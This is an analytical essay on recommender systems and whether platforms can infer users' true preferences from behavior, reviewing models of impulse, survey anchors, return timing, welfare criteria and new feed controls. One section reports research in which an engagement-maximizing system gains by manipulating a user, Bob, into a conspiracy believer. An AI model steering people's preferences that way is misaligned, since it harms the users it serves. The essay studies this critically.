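- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while she still has a use for more.
- $W$ is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time an item takes, known as her outside option.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that she still has a use for another. The paper calls this the content's "span".
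- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and carries her on. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. At first she still gets something out of the items. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and she gains $\bar v - W$ on each. Then she has had enough, but impulse may keep her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs her *W*, since she gets nothing from the item and gives up the time. Adding the two phases gives the expected value of the visit, *S*, and the expected number of items, *T*:

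$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \max\left(\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\ 0\right) \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

System 2 predicts how the visit will go on average. If the expected value is negative, the user stays away, and both *S* and *T* are zero. The table shows what happens as moreishness rises, using invented values of $\bar v$ = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
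|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

For every extra item she consumes on impulse, the visit gets one item longer and she loses *W*. If a platform keeps trying slightly more moreish content, engagement therefore rises at each step until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. They liken the sudden exit to going "cold turkey" and note that people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

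The table also suggests how people can keep returning to an app while sincerely saying they want to use it less. At *p* = 0.75, the user sees three more items per visit than she wanted, but she is still better off visiting than staying away.

So, on average, nobody in this model loses by visiting. The harm is that visits are worth less than they could be. Someone could be worse off for having the app at all only if she misjudges the value of a visit or doesn't decide to visit. The paper mentions a case where she doesn't decide, because a friend shares a video inside another app and she is watching before system 2 could refuse.

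Moreish content isn't always bad for users either, since the items people can't resist are often ones they enjoy. Suppose $\bar v$ rises with moreishness, as 3 + 2*p*, and nothing else in the example changes. The value of a visit then rises from 4 at *p* = 0 to a peak of 5 at *p* = 0.5. A platform that maximizes engagement would raise *p* further, to about 0.88, where she sees 9.5 items per visit and gains nothing.

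Engagement can diverge from value even when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that if the most engaging feed isn't the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer with less valuable items. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap, and *W* is again 1. One short video worth 5 to her gives a net gain of 4. A series of five videos worth 1.5 each produces more engagement but a net gain of only 2.5, even though she chooses each one deliberately. Engagement is a good guide to value when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable.

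Design also affects moreishness. A page that suggests several videos gives system 2 better options, but any of the thumbnails may set off an impulse. If each of ten thumbnails independently has a 10% chance of setting one off, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the paper's examples, the number of suggestions that is best for the user tends to be lower than the number that maximizes engagement, though the reverse can happen.

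### Users who try to train the feed

These users foresee their own behavior but don't try to influence what the platform shows them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who do try to. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 determines for how long.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens for 10 minutes on average when she accepts a suggestion of the singer, and for 4 when she accepts calm music. An algorithm that maximizes listening time will suggest the singer unless the listener refuses often enough. If she always accepts calm music, she has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time for the algorithm to favor calm music. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now and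 benefits only through later suggestions.

Shirali proves that training the algorithm is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. Other users end up with recommendations that serve the algorithm's objective. The necessary planning horizon can be long, but it shrinks considerably if users can signal dislike with a small, deliberate effort, such as an extra click on a button. The button works because pressing it takes effort and brings no enjoyment, so only someone who wants different recommendations has a reason to press it.

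### Two feeds with identical session data

Without such a signal, a platform can't recover the hidden value from how long people stay. Swapping *p* and *q* changes neither $\mathbb{E}[T]$ nor the model's whole distribution of visit lengths, because a visit is made up of two random runs of items, and their total doesn't depend on which run comes from interest and which from impulse.

Suppose a "chips" feed has *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.75, and a "salad" feed has these numbers reversed. If $\bar v$ = 3 and *W* = 1 for both, people view an average of five items per visit on either feed, with the same mix of short and long visits. A visit is worth 1 on the chips feed and 7 on the salad feed, but recording more visits wouldn't help to tell the feeds apart.

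Kleinberg and colleagues accept that behavior within a session can't settle this, and suggest other evidence. A platform could survey a few people after their visits. In the example, visits of ten items leave people 1.5 worse off on average on the chips feed and 14.5 better off on the salad feed, so even a small, noisy survey should show a difference. The platform could also watch how many people open the app. If a change makes visits longer but drives away users with better things to do, it has probably made the feed more moreish.

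Another test inserts a prompt suggesting a break, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. On the chips feed, three of the five items in an average visit come after the user has had enough, compared with one of five on the salad feed. The prompt should therefore shorten visits much more on the chips feed. Each test relies on an assumption from outside the data, for example that people answer the survey accurately or that someone who leaves at a prompt is acting on her considered judgment.

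### Tying value to a rare complaint

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used the "See less often" button on Twitter notifications to help infer whether users valued the tweets suggested to them. Their data covered three days of notifications sent to millions of users. They assumed that nobody ever clicks the button on a tweet they value, and they call such a signal an anchor. Their latent-variable model, a statistical model with an unobserved variable (here, whether the user values the tweet), connects the anchor to clicks, replies and other behavior through that variable.

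An invented example shows how an anchor can reveal a hidden value. Suppose people complain about 1% of the notifications they open. If they complain about 4% of the opened notifications they don't value, and never about the ones they do, then they don't value a quarter of the notifications they open, because 4% of a quarter is 1%. They value the other 75%.

The platform can count complaints, but it can't observe the 4%, because it doesn't know which notifications were unwanted. If people instead complain about only 2% of the unwanted notifications they open, the same data imply that half of the opened notifications are unwanted.

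Something similar happened with the real data. Milli and colleagues compared two versions of the model on the same data. In the first, opening a notification had no direct effect on whether people complained, and a click implied a 0.316 probability that the user valued the tweet. The second added direct links from clicking and opening to complaining, which raised that probability to 0.652. The probability implied by lingering on a tweet for more than 20 seconds rose from 0.296 to 0.991.

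They added the links because people complained more often after opening a notification, probably because people needed to read the tweet before judging it. But people would also complain more after opening if the tweets that tempt them to click tend to be worse. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing something about why people click.

The model also needed an estimate of how often people open the notifications they value. Milli and her co-authors compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose that people open 6% of the random notifications and 8% of the chosen ones. Under these assumptions, they would open 10% of the notifications they value and 6% of the ones they don't, so opening a notification counts as a sign of value. But an algorithm that is only good at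 attracting clicks would produce the same open rates of 6% and 8%. The researchers acknowledge this problem and call the method a heuristic to use with care.

The choice of anchor partly determines what "value" means in the model. The researchers warn against using likes as the anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. "See less often" also has a weakness, because the people most absorbed in a quarrel may be the least likely to click it. The model could then treat their long attention and silence as signs that they value the quarrel.

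### Reading the timing of return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, infer the hidden value from when people return. They assume that a satisfying visit raises the chance of another visit for a long time, while a merely moreish one raises it only briefly. Suppose a user tends to come back within the hour after watching celebrity gossip but is no more likely to visit later in the week, whereas after science videos she visits more often for several days. Their method would classify gossip as moreish and science videos as useful to her.

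The model is a Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for earthquakes, where each event temporarily raises the chance of another. The rate at which a user opens the app at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left(\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right)$$

Here μ is her usual rate of visiting, and the sum runs over her past visits, each at a time *t′*. α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of further visits that a past visit sets off through impulse and through value, and both depend on what she saw. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which these two effects fade, and the impulsive effect fades faster (β₁ > β₂). In the main simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so one unit of time after a visit, the impulsive effect has fallen to 2% of its initial strength and the effect of value to 37%.

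Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on visits will reveal both effects if the effects fade at different speeds and the content varies enough between visits. The proof also requires that what the platform shows at a given time doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real recommenders will often break this condition, because they learn from each visit.

They tested the method only on data simulated from their own model. Errors in estimating the user's two sets of tastes were very high when the effects faded equally fast, and fell sharply as the difference in speed grew. That test used about a million visits by a single simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten visits a day. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, but that requires knowing which users are similar.

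A larger problem is that the researchers interpret the slow effect as value, but their proof only shows how to separate it from a fast effect. A habit can also last for years, and they say they don't model long-term addiction. Conversely, someone who finds a job through a website may be delighted and never go back. The researchers reply that earlier studies found a positive correlation between value and long-term retention, so they expect their method to give better information than engagement does, at least on average across users.

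### From behavior to a state of mind

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the argument beyond recommender systems with the example of a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. She can't resist Doritos, so she used to buy only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces them with large ones, and she eats far more than she wants to. It has predicted her eating very accurately without learning what she prefers.

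They call it an inversion problem when the goal is to learn a state of mind but the data record only behavior. They compare this to the situation of a submarine commander who can't see out. Sonar measures how long a sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, she needs to know how the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity, and collecting more echoes wouldn't make up for not knowing this.

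A science of inversion would supply a psychological account of how preferences lead to clicks, which would play the role that physics plays for the commander. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors know of no formal technique that does this yet. As a start, they suggest that platforms be especially careful with content that people often click on but seldom finish, because clicking probably takes less thought than reading an article to the end. The most common signals are likely to be the most automatic, which fits the claim in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) that behavior recorded in high volume disproportionately reflects fast, emotional reactions.

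The audit of Facebook's bias against friends from other groups illustrates the approach. *The Inversion Problem* reports that users surveyed in the audit said they valued posts by friends inside and outside their own group about equally. In a laboratory version of a recommender, time pressure seemed to make people's choices more biased. Together with the finding that friend suggestions were less biased, these results support the idea that the bias comes from automatic behavior.

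Correcting for the bias would still require a numerical model. Suppose it is 10 points for the most automatic behavior on record and 6 for the most deliberate. The platform can't tell from this data whether the bias would be 4 or 0 if people thought carefully, because nobody on the platform chooses that carefully. A small survey can help estimate that number, and the platform can extend the answers to similar people and items, much as Meta predicts which posts people will find worth their time.

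### Which signal to trust first

The main objection to all these methods is that the same data fit different hidden values unless someone first decides which signal to trust. *Recommendation and Temptation* is a clear example. Its model gives each film an "enrichment", the lasting value a person gets from it, and a "temptation", its immediate appeal. Both affect the person's ratings and choices. The method separates them by assuming that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do.

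Suppose that a film's rating score is three-quarters enrichment and one-quarter temptation, and that its choice score is the reverse. Enrichment is then (3 × rating score − choice score)/2. Someone who thinks that people rate films to look cultured, and show what they value by what they watch, would swap the two scores in the formula. The scores below are invented.

| | Rating score | Choice score | Enrichment, trusting ratings | Enrichment, trusting choices |
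|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Action film | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Both assumptions reproduce the rating and choice scores perfectly, but they imply different answers about which film is better for her. The paper's test on MovieLens data can't show which assumption is right. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and which they chose, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that the ratings measured enrichment alone, and judged each recommender by how much enrichment it delivered.

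Nobody can check an estimate of hidden value the way they can check a sonar reading. Physicists can measure the speed of sound in water separately, and a diver can see whether the rock is where the sonar indicated. *The Inversion Problem* concedes in a footnote that we can never hope to measure "true preferences", and defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, which already favors the deliberate system.

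One reply is that every method makes such assumptions. Ranking by engagement assumes that impulse plays no part, which in the two-system model means setting *p* to zero. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks clicks need no interpretation, but it also means that estimating a hidden value is not a neutral way to settle whether to trust behavior or statements. Milli and her co-authors rely on an explicit complaint, while Agarwal and his co-authors rely on long-term behavior, which defenders of revealed preference already consider the best kind of evidence. If people complain about political quarrels but keep coming back for them over many weeks, the two methods could easily reach opposite conclusions.

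A stronger reply is that data can count against some assumptions even if they can't prove any of them right. Milli and colleagues' simplest model assumed that a user's behaviors are unrelated once one knows whether she values the tweet. It put the probability that a click indicates value at −1.19, which is impossible. The model without the links from opening to complaining gave −0.93 for users who turned notifications off, while the model with the links gave −0.07, close to the expected zero. The researchers therefore had a better reason to prefer the links than the results looking sensible. Experiments can go further by changing impulse without changing the content, as a break prompt does. If people leave at the prompt, later say they were glad to, and come back as often as before, it is hard to argue that they wanted the longer visit.

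An incomplete estimate can also be useful. Search engines improved their rankings by using eye-tracking studies to correct for the extra clicks that top results get, without a full theory of what searchers want. For cases that remain unclear, *The Inversion Problem* proposes a "psychological uncertainty interval", a range of values instead of a single figure. A film that scores 6 for both ratings and choices has an enrichment of 6 on either assumption, so the range is narrow and the platform can recommend it with some confidence. The range is 1.5 to 7.5 for the documentary and 4.5 to 6.5 for the action film. Because these ranges overlap, the platform needs a further reason to trust her ratings or her choices before it can rank the two films. It could get one by asking her whether she wants it to follow her ratings or her choices.

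## The view that there is no single true preference and the user should decide

Some economists doubt that there is always a true preference behind a subscriber's ratings and choices. In their view, she may have wanted a documentary on Wednesday and an action film on Saturday without having any deeper preference between the two. If so, no survey or statistical model can reveal which film she really prefers. People who accept this tend to conclude that the platform should let her decide what it shows.

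### The rational agent inside the shell

Behavioral economists often treat some of a person's conflicting choices as mistakes and try to work out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited thinking ability and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that economists who use this method treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell and try to recover that agent's preferences. Infante and colleagues know of no psychological basis for such an agent.

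Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. To find out which Joe really prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much healthier the fruit is. He still has to judge how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth, and they know of no rule of reasoning that would settle this. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he makes no error by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does.

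If a rational person must settle on one or the other, SuperReasoner could do so by inventing a preference, but nothing suggests that Joe had that preference all along. Similarly, a subscriber who knows all about both films may still have no fixed way to weigh an evening's fun against a lasting interest.

Planning ahead doesn't give a neutral answer either. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. The time of choosing is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but the experiment doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack is the right choice. Someone who saves a documentary to watch later may likewise be influenced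 by their mood when they save it.

The two-system model of the guest who ate all the potato chips counts the deliberate system's preferences as his own. Infante and colleagues accept that such a model may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit, but they see no reason to assume that the deliberate system has complete and consistent preferences about everything else. The deliberate system evolved later than the impulsive one, and may mostly help when the impulsive one runs into difficulty.

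The critique shows that a hidden preference need not exist, but it doesn't show that none ever does. Infante and colleagues accept that people make clear mistakes, such as buying the same electricity at a higher price because the tariffs are confusing. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that economists can correct inconsistent preferences without assuming an inner agent, by asking whether a person's attitudes are coherent instead of how she reasons. Infante and colleagues also accept simplified models of a person's preferences, as long as nobody claims that she had those preferences all along. A platform could likewise use an estimate of hidden value as a working tool without treating it as a discovery about the user.

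### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set out a way to judge what is better for someone whose choices conflict, without guessing at what lies behind them. Their criterion is

$$x \; P^{*} \; y \iff y \notin C(X, d) \text{ for every } (X, d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Here *X* is the set of options, and *C*(*X*, *d*) contains the options the person is willing to choose from it. The "ancillary condition" *d* is a circumstance, such as the date or display order, that may affect her choice but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to her welfare. *G* is the set of choice situations that count as guidance. In words, *x* ranks above *y* only if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

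When choices never conflict, this ranking is the same as ordinary revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking is never circular, however erratic the choices, and that any other criterion that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

Suppose the subscriber could have chosen either film on each day. She chose the documentary on Wednesday and the action film on Saturday. Because she chose each film once when the other was available, the criterion ranks neither above the other. The earlier example of present bias set the documentary's value over the following weeks at 5. Changing only that number shows when the criterion ranks one film above the other.

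| Later value of the documentary | Choice on Wednesday | Choice on Saturday | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Action film | Action film | Action film |
| Between 3 and 6 | Documentary | Action film | Neither |
| Above 6 | Documentary | Documentary | Documentary |

The criterion cannot rank the two options in exactly the range where she plans one thing and does another. To rank them, somebody has to remove one of the two choices from *G*, and the choices themselves don't show which one to remove. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of reversal and find a case for removing either. Some people would drop the later choice because temptation distorts it, while others would drop the earlier one because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them.

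The subscriber also cannot settle the question by deciding in advance which of her choices should count. She would have to decide before Saturday evening, while she is away from the temptation, and Wednesday's choice is disputable for that same reason. Choosing between that decision and her behavior on Saturday would raise the same problem again.

Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice if the person misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know that the cars come from the right. Saturday's choice is a mistake of this kind if the documentary was so far down the screen that the subscriber didn't notice it. Only Wednesday's choice then counts, so the documentary ranks higher. If she saw both films and felt more drawn to the action film, she made no mistake in this sense. Bernheim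 and Rangel treat hunger as something that affects how good an option is for a person. Tiredness is presumably similar, so choosing an action film when she is exhausted on Saturday doesn't contradict a preference for documentaries on other evenings.

No platform could rank a feed by this criterion. If a user picks documentaries over action films on 99 evenings and action films on the hundredth, the criterion no longer ranks either kind above the other, and click data contain many such exceptions. Bernheim writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer fully agrees with all his earlier positions, though his *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) still defends the field against Sugden's criticism. The criterion is most useful for showing that conflicting choices establish little until someone decides which to disregard.

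### When the feed changes the person

Even a platform that knew exactly what a user wanted today could change what she wants by acting on that knowledge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with an invented user called Bob. Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and then wants to see them always.

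In the example, Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur loses 100 on the first exposure, recovers it on the second and is ahead from the third. If it plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, whether or not anyone intends this. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time have this kind of goal, because they score each click by what the user wants when clicking.

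One might fix this by choosing more carefully which of Bob's preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each. Five of the rules name a set of preferences to follow:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | The system gains by making him easier to please |
| Those he ends up with | The system may change him in any way he later approves of |
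| Those he started with | The system holds him to old wishes after he has good reason to drop them |
| Those he would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on them, and may still influence him badly |
| Those that someone judges to be correct | Someone has to make that judgment |

Another rule has the system ignore the future, which still rewards clickbait. Of the remaining two, one forbids any influence on Bob's preferences, and the other allows only policies that every possible version of Bob prefers to having no system. Both are safe but often leave the system nothing to do. The last rule works much like Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, with versions of a person in place of occasions of choice, and it likewise gives no guidance when those versions disagree.

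The numbers in Bob's story would also fit a man who hates his first opera and loves every later one, which most people would call an education. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the same influence look welcome, so a record of satisfaction can't show which kind of change took place.

These examples show that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real feeds change what people want. In the experiment on X, the ranked feed had a lasting effect on whom people followed, which may or may not reflect a change in what they wanted.

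### From accuracy to authority

If a user has no settled preference behind her conflicting choices, and the feed can change the preferences she does have, a platform can't justify its ranking by claiming to have measured her preferences correctly. It needs a reason to act on one of them rather than another. Carroll and colleagues therefore ask which preferences should have "authority and legitimacy".

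Infante and colleagues suggest that if the officials who make public policy are the citizens' agents, citizens who know that their choices vary with the context may still want officials to respect those choices. Sugden develops this idea in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, where he puts people's opportunity to choose ahead of their welfare. Banks already do something similar when they pay a customer's rent on her instruction without estimating whether she truly wants to pay it.

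On this view, a platform should follow a user's instruction because the decision is hers, whether or not she has thought hard about it. People who think considered statements should outrank behavior may favor the same feed, but they would follow the instruction because it is better evidence of what she wants than her behavior is, or because it shows, in Frankfurt's terms, which of her desires she wants to act on.

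An obvious objection is that she also decided to watch the action film. One reply is that she was deciding how to spend Saturday evening, whereas when she gives the platform an instruction, she is deciding what it should offer her next week. The platform can respect both decisions by letting her watch what she likes without treating her viewing as a request for more of the same.

People sometimes use their behavior to show a recommender system what they want. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, found users who kept following accounts mainly to shape their feeds. Some talked loudly about a topic near their phones, hoping the app would overhear. Twelve participants had quit or switched platforms when their feeds no longer suited them or grew repetitive, and one of them took the break to let the system "cool down". People probably use such methods less often when they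 can tell the platform directly what they want.

### The controls now on offer

On October 13, 2026, Facebook added controls that accept instructions in plain language. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that users can add or remove topics from the interests the system has inferred, or tell a chatbot what they want. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. When users mark a post as "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it, and the company says their recommendations change in real time.

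Instagram's Your Algorithm works in a similar way. All US users can open it from the Reels feed and look at sample videos for each topic, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. Ranking systems have long stored posts as coordinates on a kind of map, with similar posts close together. In an account carried by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram explains that language models can now name a cluster of these posts, such as "men's fashion". A system has to be able to name clusters before it can show users their interests and let them make corrections.

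TikTok's Manage Topics gives users sliders for more than ten broad topics, which Social Media Today calls a bit "ham-fisted". ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content* reports that TikTok has also tested a setting there for AI-generated content. The sliders are coarse, but users can see what each one is supposed to do. A written request, such as one for local news without crime stories, can be far more exact, but users depend on the system to interpret it correctly.

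On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a user can change her feed by writing "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what she wants to see. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests using it to see more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a television show she hasn't caught up on. The requests expire after three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That works for a basketball game but much less well for someone who wants less diet advice, and she may not want to ask for that in public.

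### When later behavior contradicts an instruction

Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks what happens when a user's instruction conflicts with what they do next. In *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines a woman who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but her feed may keep showing her content about the illness. Trattner asks why last month's behavior should count for more than what she deliberately asks for today.

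Meta combines instructions with its existing signals, so later behavior can outweigh an instruction. Suppose videos about the illness score 0.6 and other videos score 0.4. She asks to see less about the illness, and the platform subtracts 0.3 from the score of those videos, so she no longer sees them. A month later she reads one article about a new treatment. The platform's prediction for the videos rises to 0.75, which leaves them at 0.45 after the subtraction, and they return to the top. She hasn't withdrawn her request, but the platform doesn't tell her that it has stopped working.

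Trattner proposes that when a user explicitly pauses or removes a topic, the choice should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. He also wants platforms to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and to explain what they will recommend instead. He would let a softer request to "show less" adapt to later behavior, as long as users know this. Removing a topic from recommendations needn't affect search or the accounts a person follows, so someone who has removed disaster videos could still look up a flood near her home.

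A full reset is less precise. Instagram offers one but then immediately starts learning from the user's behavior again, so the same kinds of clicks can bring back a topic the user wanted gone.

EU law covers only part of this. According to Trattner, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order items, users must have direct access to the setting that lets them choose and change the order. Under Article 38, the largest platforms and search engines must also let users choose at least one version of each recommender that works without profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. Neither article creates a general right to a full reset, and an option without profiling doesn't help someone who wants to keep a personalized feed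 and correct one thing in it.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to Trattner's proposal. They recommend permanent resets and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when judging whether platforms meet their legal duties toward minors. Trattner wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to add protections for all users.

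### Do the controls work?

Some TikTok users complained that the "Not Interested" button didn't remember their preferences. Researchers at Northeastern University tested this in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) by running automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app. One account searched for a topic and watched the first 25 results to signal interest. The researchers then made copies of this account with the same viewing history. Some copies skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked each one "Not Interested".

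Both methods reduced content on the topic. The accounts that used the button are more informative because they sent TikTok contradictory signals, viewing a video and then rejecting it, and the rejection still had an effect. The comparison with skipping is harder to interpret because those accounts skipped every video, which gave TikTok no indication of what they would have preferred. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that the button doesn't always work as advertised and that users remain at the company's mercy.

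A real user described similar trouble in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*. After finishing one long video, the participant had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to offset it. One person's account can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how watching one video can count for more than one explicit refusal.

Trattner suggests testing controls over time by checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Automated accounts could run both checks, but finding out whether people understand what a control is supposed to do requires a study of actual users.

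### Ill-judged instructions and people who give none

People can give foolish instructions. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, a 2026 user study, gave some news readers one slider for topics and another for political stance, and told them they could use the stance slider to get more articles in their preferred stance. A reader who pushes that slider to the end may know less about the other side than she would like. A defender of user authority can answer that she could equally subscribe to a partisan newspaper, and that a slider is easier to reverse than a subscription. This answer applies to instructions that mainly affect the person who gives them, so it does not justify a platform spreading false medical claims because some users asked for them.

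A user's instructions can also conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food. Under Trattner's rule, the later instruction takes priority because she deliberately changed the earlier one. But Alice had asked for protection against this change of mind, like someone who locks herself out of an app for the evening. A platform could offer a removal that a user can cancel only after a day's delay, though she would have to choose the delay before she changed her mind.

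Bob is a harder case because once the feed has made him a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories, and a platform that follows his instructions will be acting on a preference its own feed created. A lasting removal gives the feed much less chance to change him if he excludes the topic beforehand, but few people think to exclude something they have never seen.

Many people give no instructions, just as very few turned on Meta's setting for hiding like counts. This may be partly because they don't know the controls exist. In a survey of American adults for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), only 56% knew that YouTube has a "Not interested" button, while 94% knew about "Dislike". Yet 83% of those who answered a question about using "Not interested" to remove unwanted recommendations had done so, compared with 38% for "Dislike".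 A single use was enough to count, but the figures suggest that more people would use "Not interested" if they knew about it.

Better publicity for the controls wouldn't reach everyone, and Trattner accepts that controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. When a user has given no instructions, a platform still has to choose between her clicks, her survey answers and some estimate of her hidden value. The principle that she should decide doesn't determine which of these the platform should use.

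## Does predicting a person better mean knowing their preferences better?

When a user has given no instructions, a platform could rely on its own predictions, on the grounds that they are better than hers. *Better than they know themselves?* (Razinsky, 2023) collects many versions of this idea. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that Google would know people better than their partners do, and perhaps better than they know themselves. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who finds the prospect alarming, says that companies and governments already do.

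People who claim that predicting a person better means knowing her preferences better rarely specify what the system predicts. It could be what she will choose, how much she will like it, or what she would endorse on reflection. A system can be good at predicting one of these and bad at the others.

### Choosing, liking and endorsing

People choose films before they know how much they will like them. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, express this in a simple model:

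$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_n \; \mathbb{E}_p[u(x_n)]$$

Here $x_n$ is what film *n* would be worth to a person once she had watched it, *p* is her beliefs about that worth before watching, and *u* converts worth into utility. She picks the film with the highest expected utility, but her expectations may be wrong.

Suppose the subscriber expects to give the documentary three stars and the action film four, but would actually give the documentary 4.5 and the action film 3.5. A system that predicts her choices perfectly will predict the action film. If it recommends that film, she watches what she would have watched anyway, so in this model the recommendation is worth nothing to her. A system that predicts how much she will like each film would recommend the documentary. If she followed that recommendation, the prediction that she would choose the action film would be wrong.

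Liking also differs from endorsement, since the midnight viewer might give every clip four stars and still regret the hour.

### From predicting choices to knowing preferences

The argument for the system can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system predicts what a person will choose more accurately than she does.
2. Whoever predicts her choices more accurately knows her preferences better.
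3. So the system knows her preferences better than she does.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "preferences" means. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the premise is nearly true by definition, but then the conclusion means little more than that the system predicts choices well. If her preferences are what she will like, the premise is true only if she chooses what she will like. If they are what she would endorse on reflection, it is true only if she chooses what she would endorse, which is in doubt when she plans to watch one film and watches another.

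Suppose a man says he has given up smoking, and a colleague correctly predicts that he will be outside with a cigarette by eleven. The colleague predicted the man's behavior better than the man did, but that doesn't show that the man wants to stop any less than he said.

The first premise is also weaker than it sounds. Netflix found that viewing records are better than ratings at predicting what people play, but a rating isn't a forecast of what someone will play. A subscriber who saves a documentary for Saturday isn't quite making a forecast either, since she is deciding what to do and may know that she often changes her mind. A fair comparison would test her viewing records against what she says she expects to watch. Chen and colleagues mention a related result from their study of an online prediction market, where traders overestimated how often people would achieve goals they had set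 themselves. The prices were corrected late, and largely by the people who had set the goals.

A platform can also predict people's choices better because it arranges the screen, even if it doesn't understand their preferences any better. For example, a service that starts the next episode automatically can predict what many people will watch next, partly because it has made that the easiest thing to do.

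Some philosophers object to comparing algorithms' predictions with people's self-understanding. Razinsky argues that the two differ in kind. In this view, people care about their experiences rather than receiving them as data, and interpreting those experiences is part of being the person who has them. Razinsky accepts that people understand themselves only partially and with bias, and that algorithms can outperform them, but denies that algorithms therefore understand them better.

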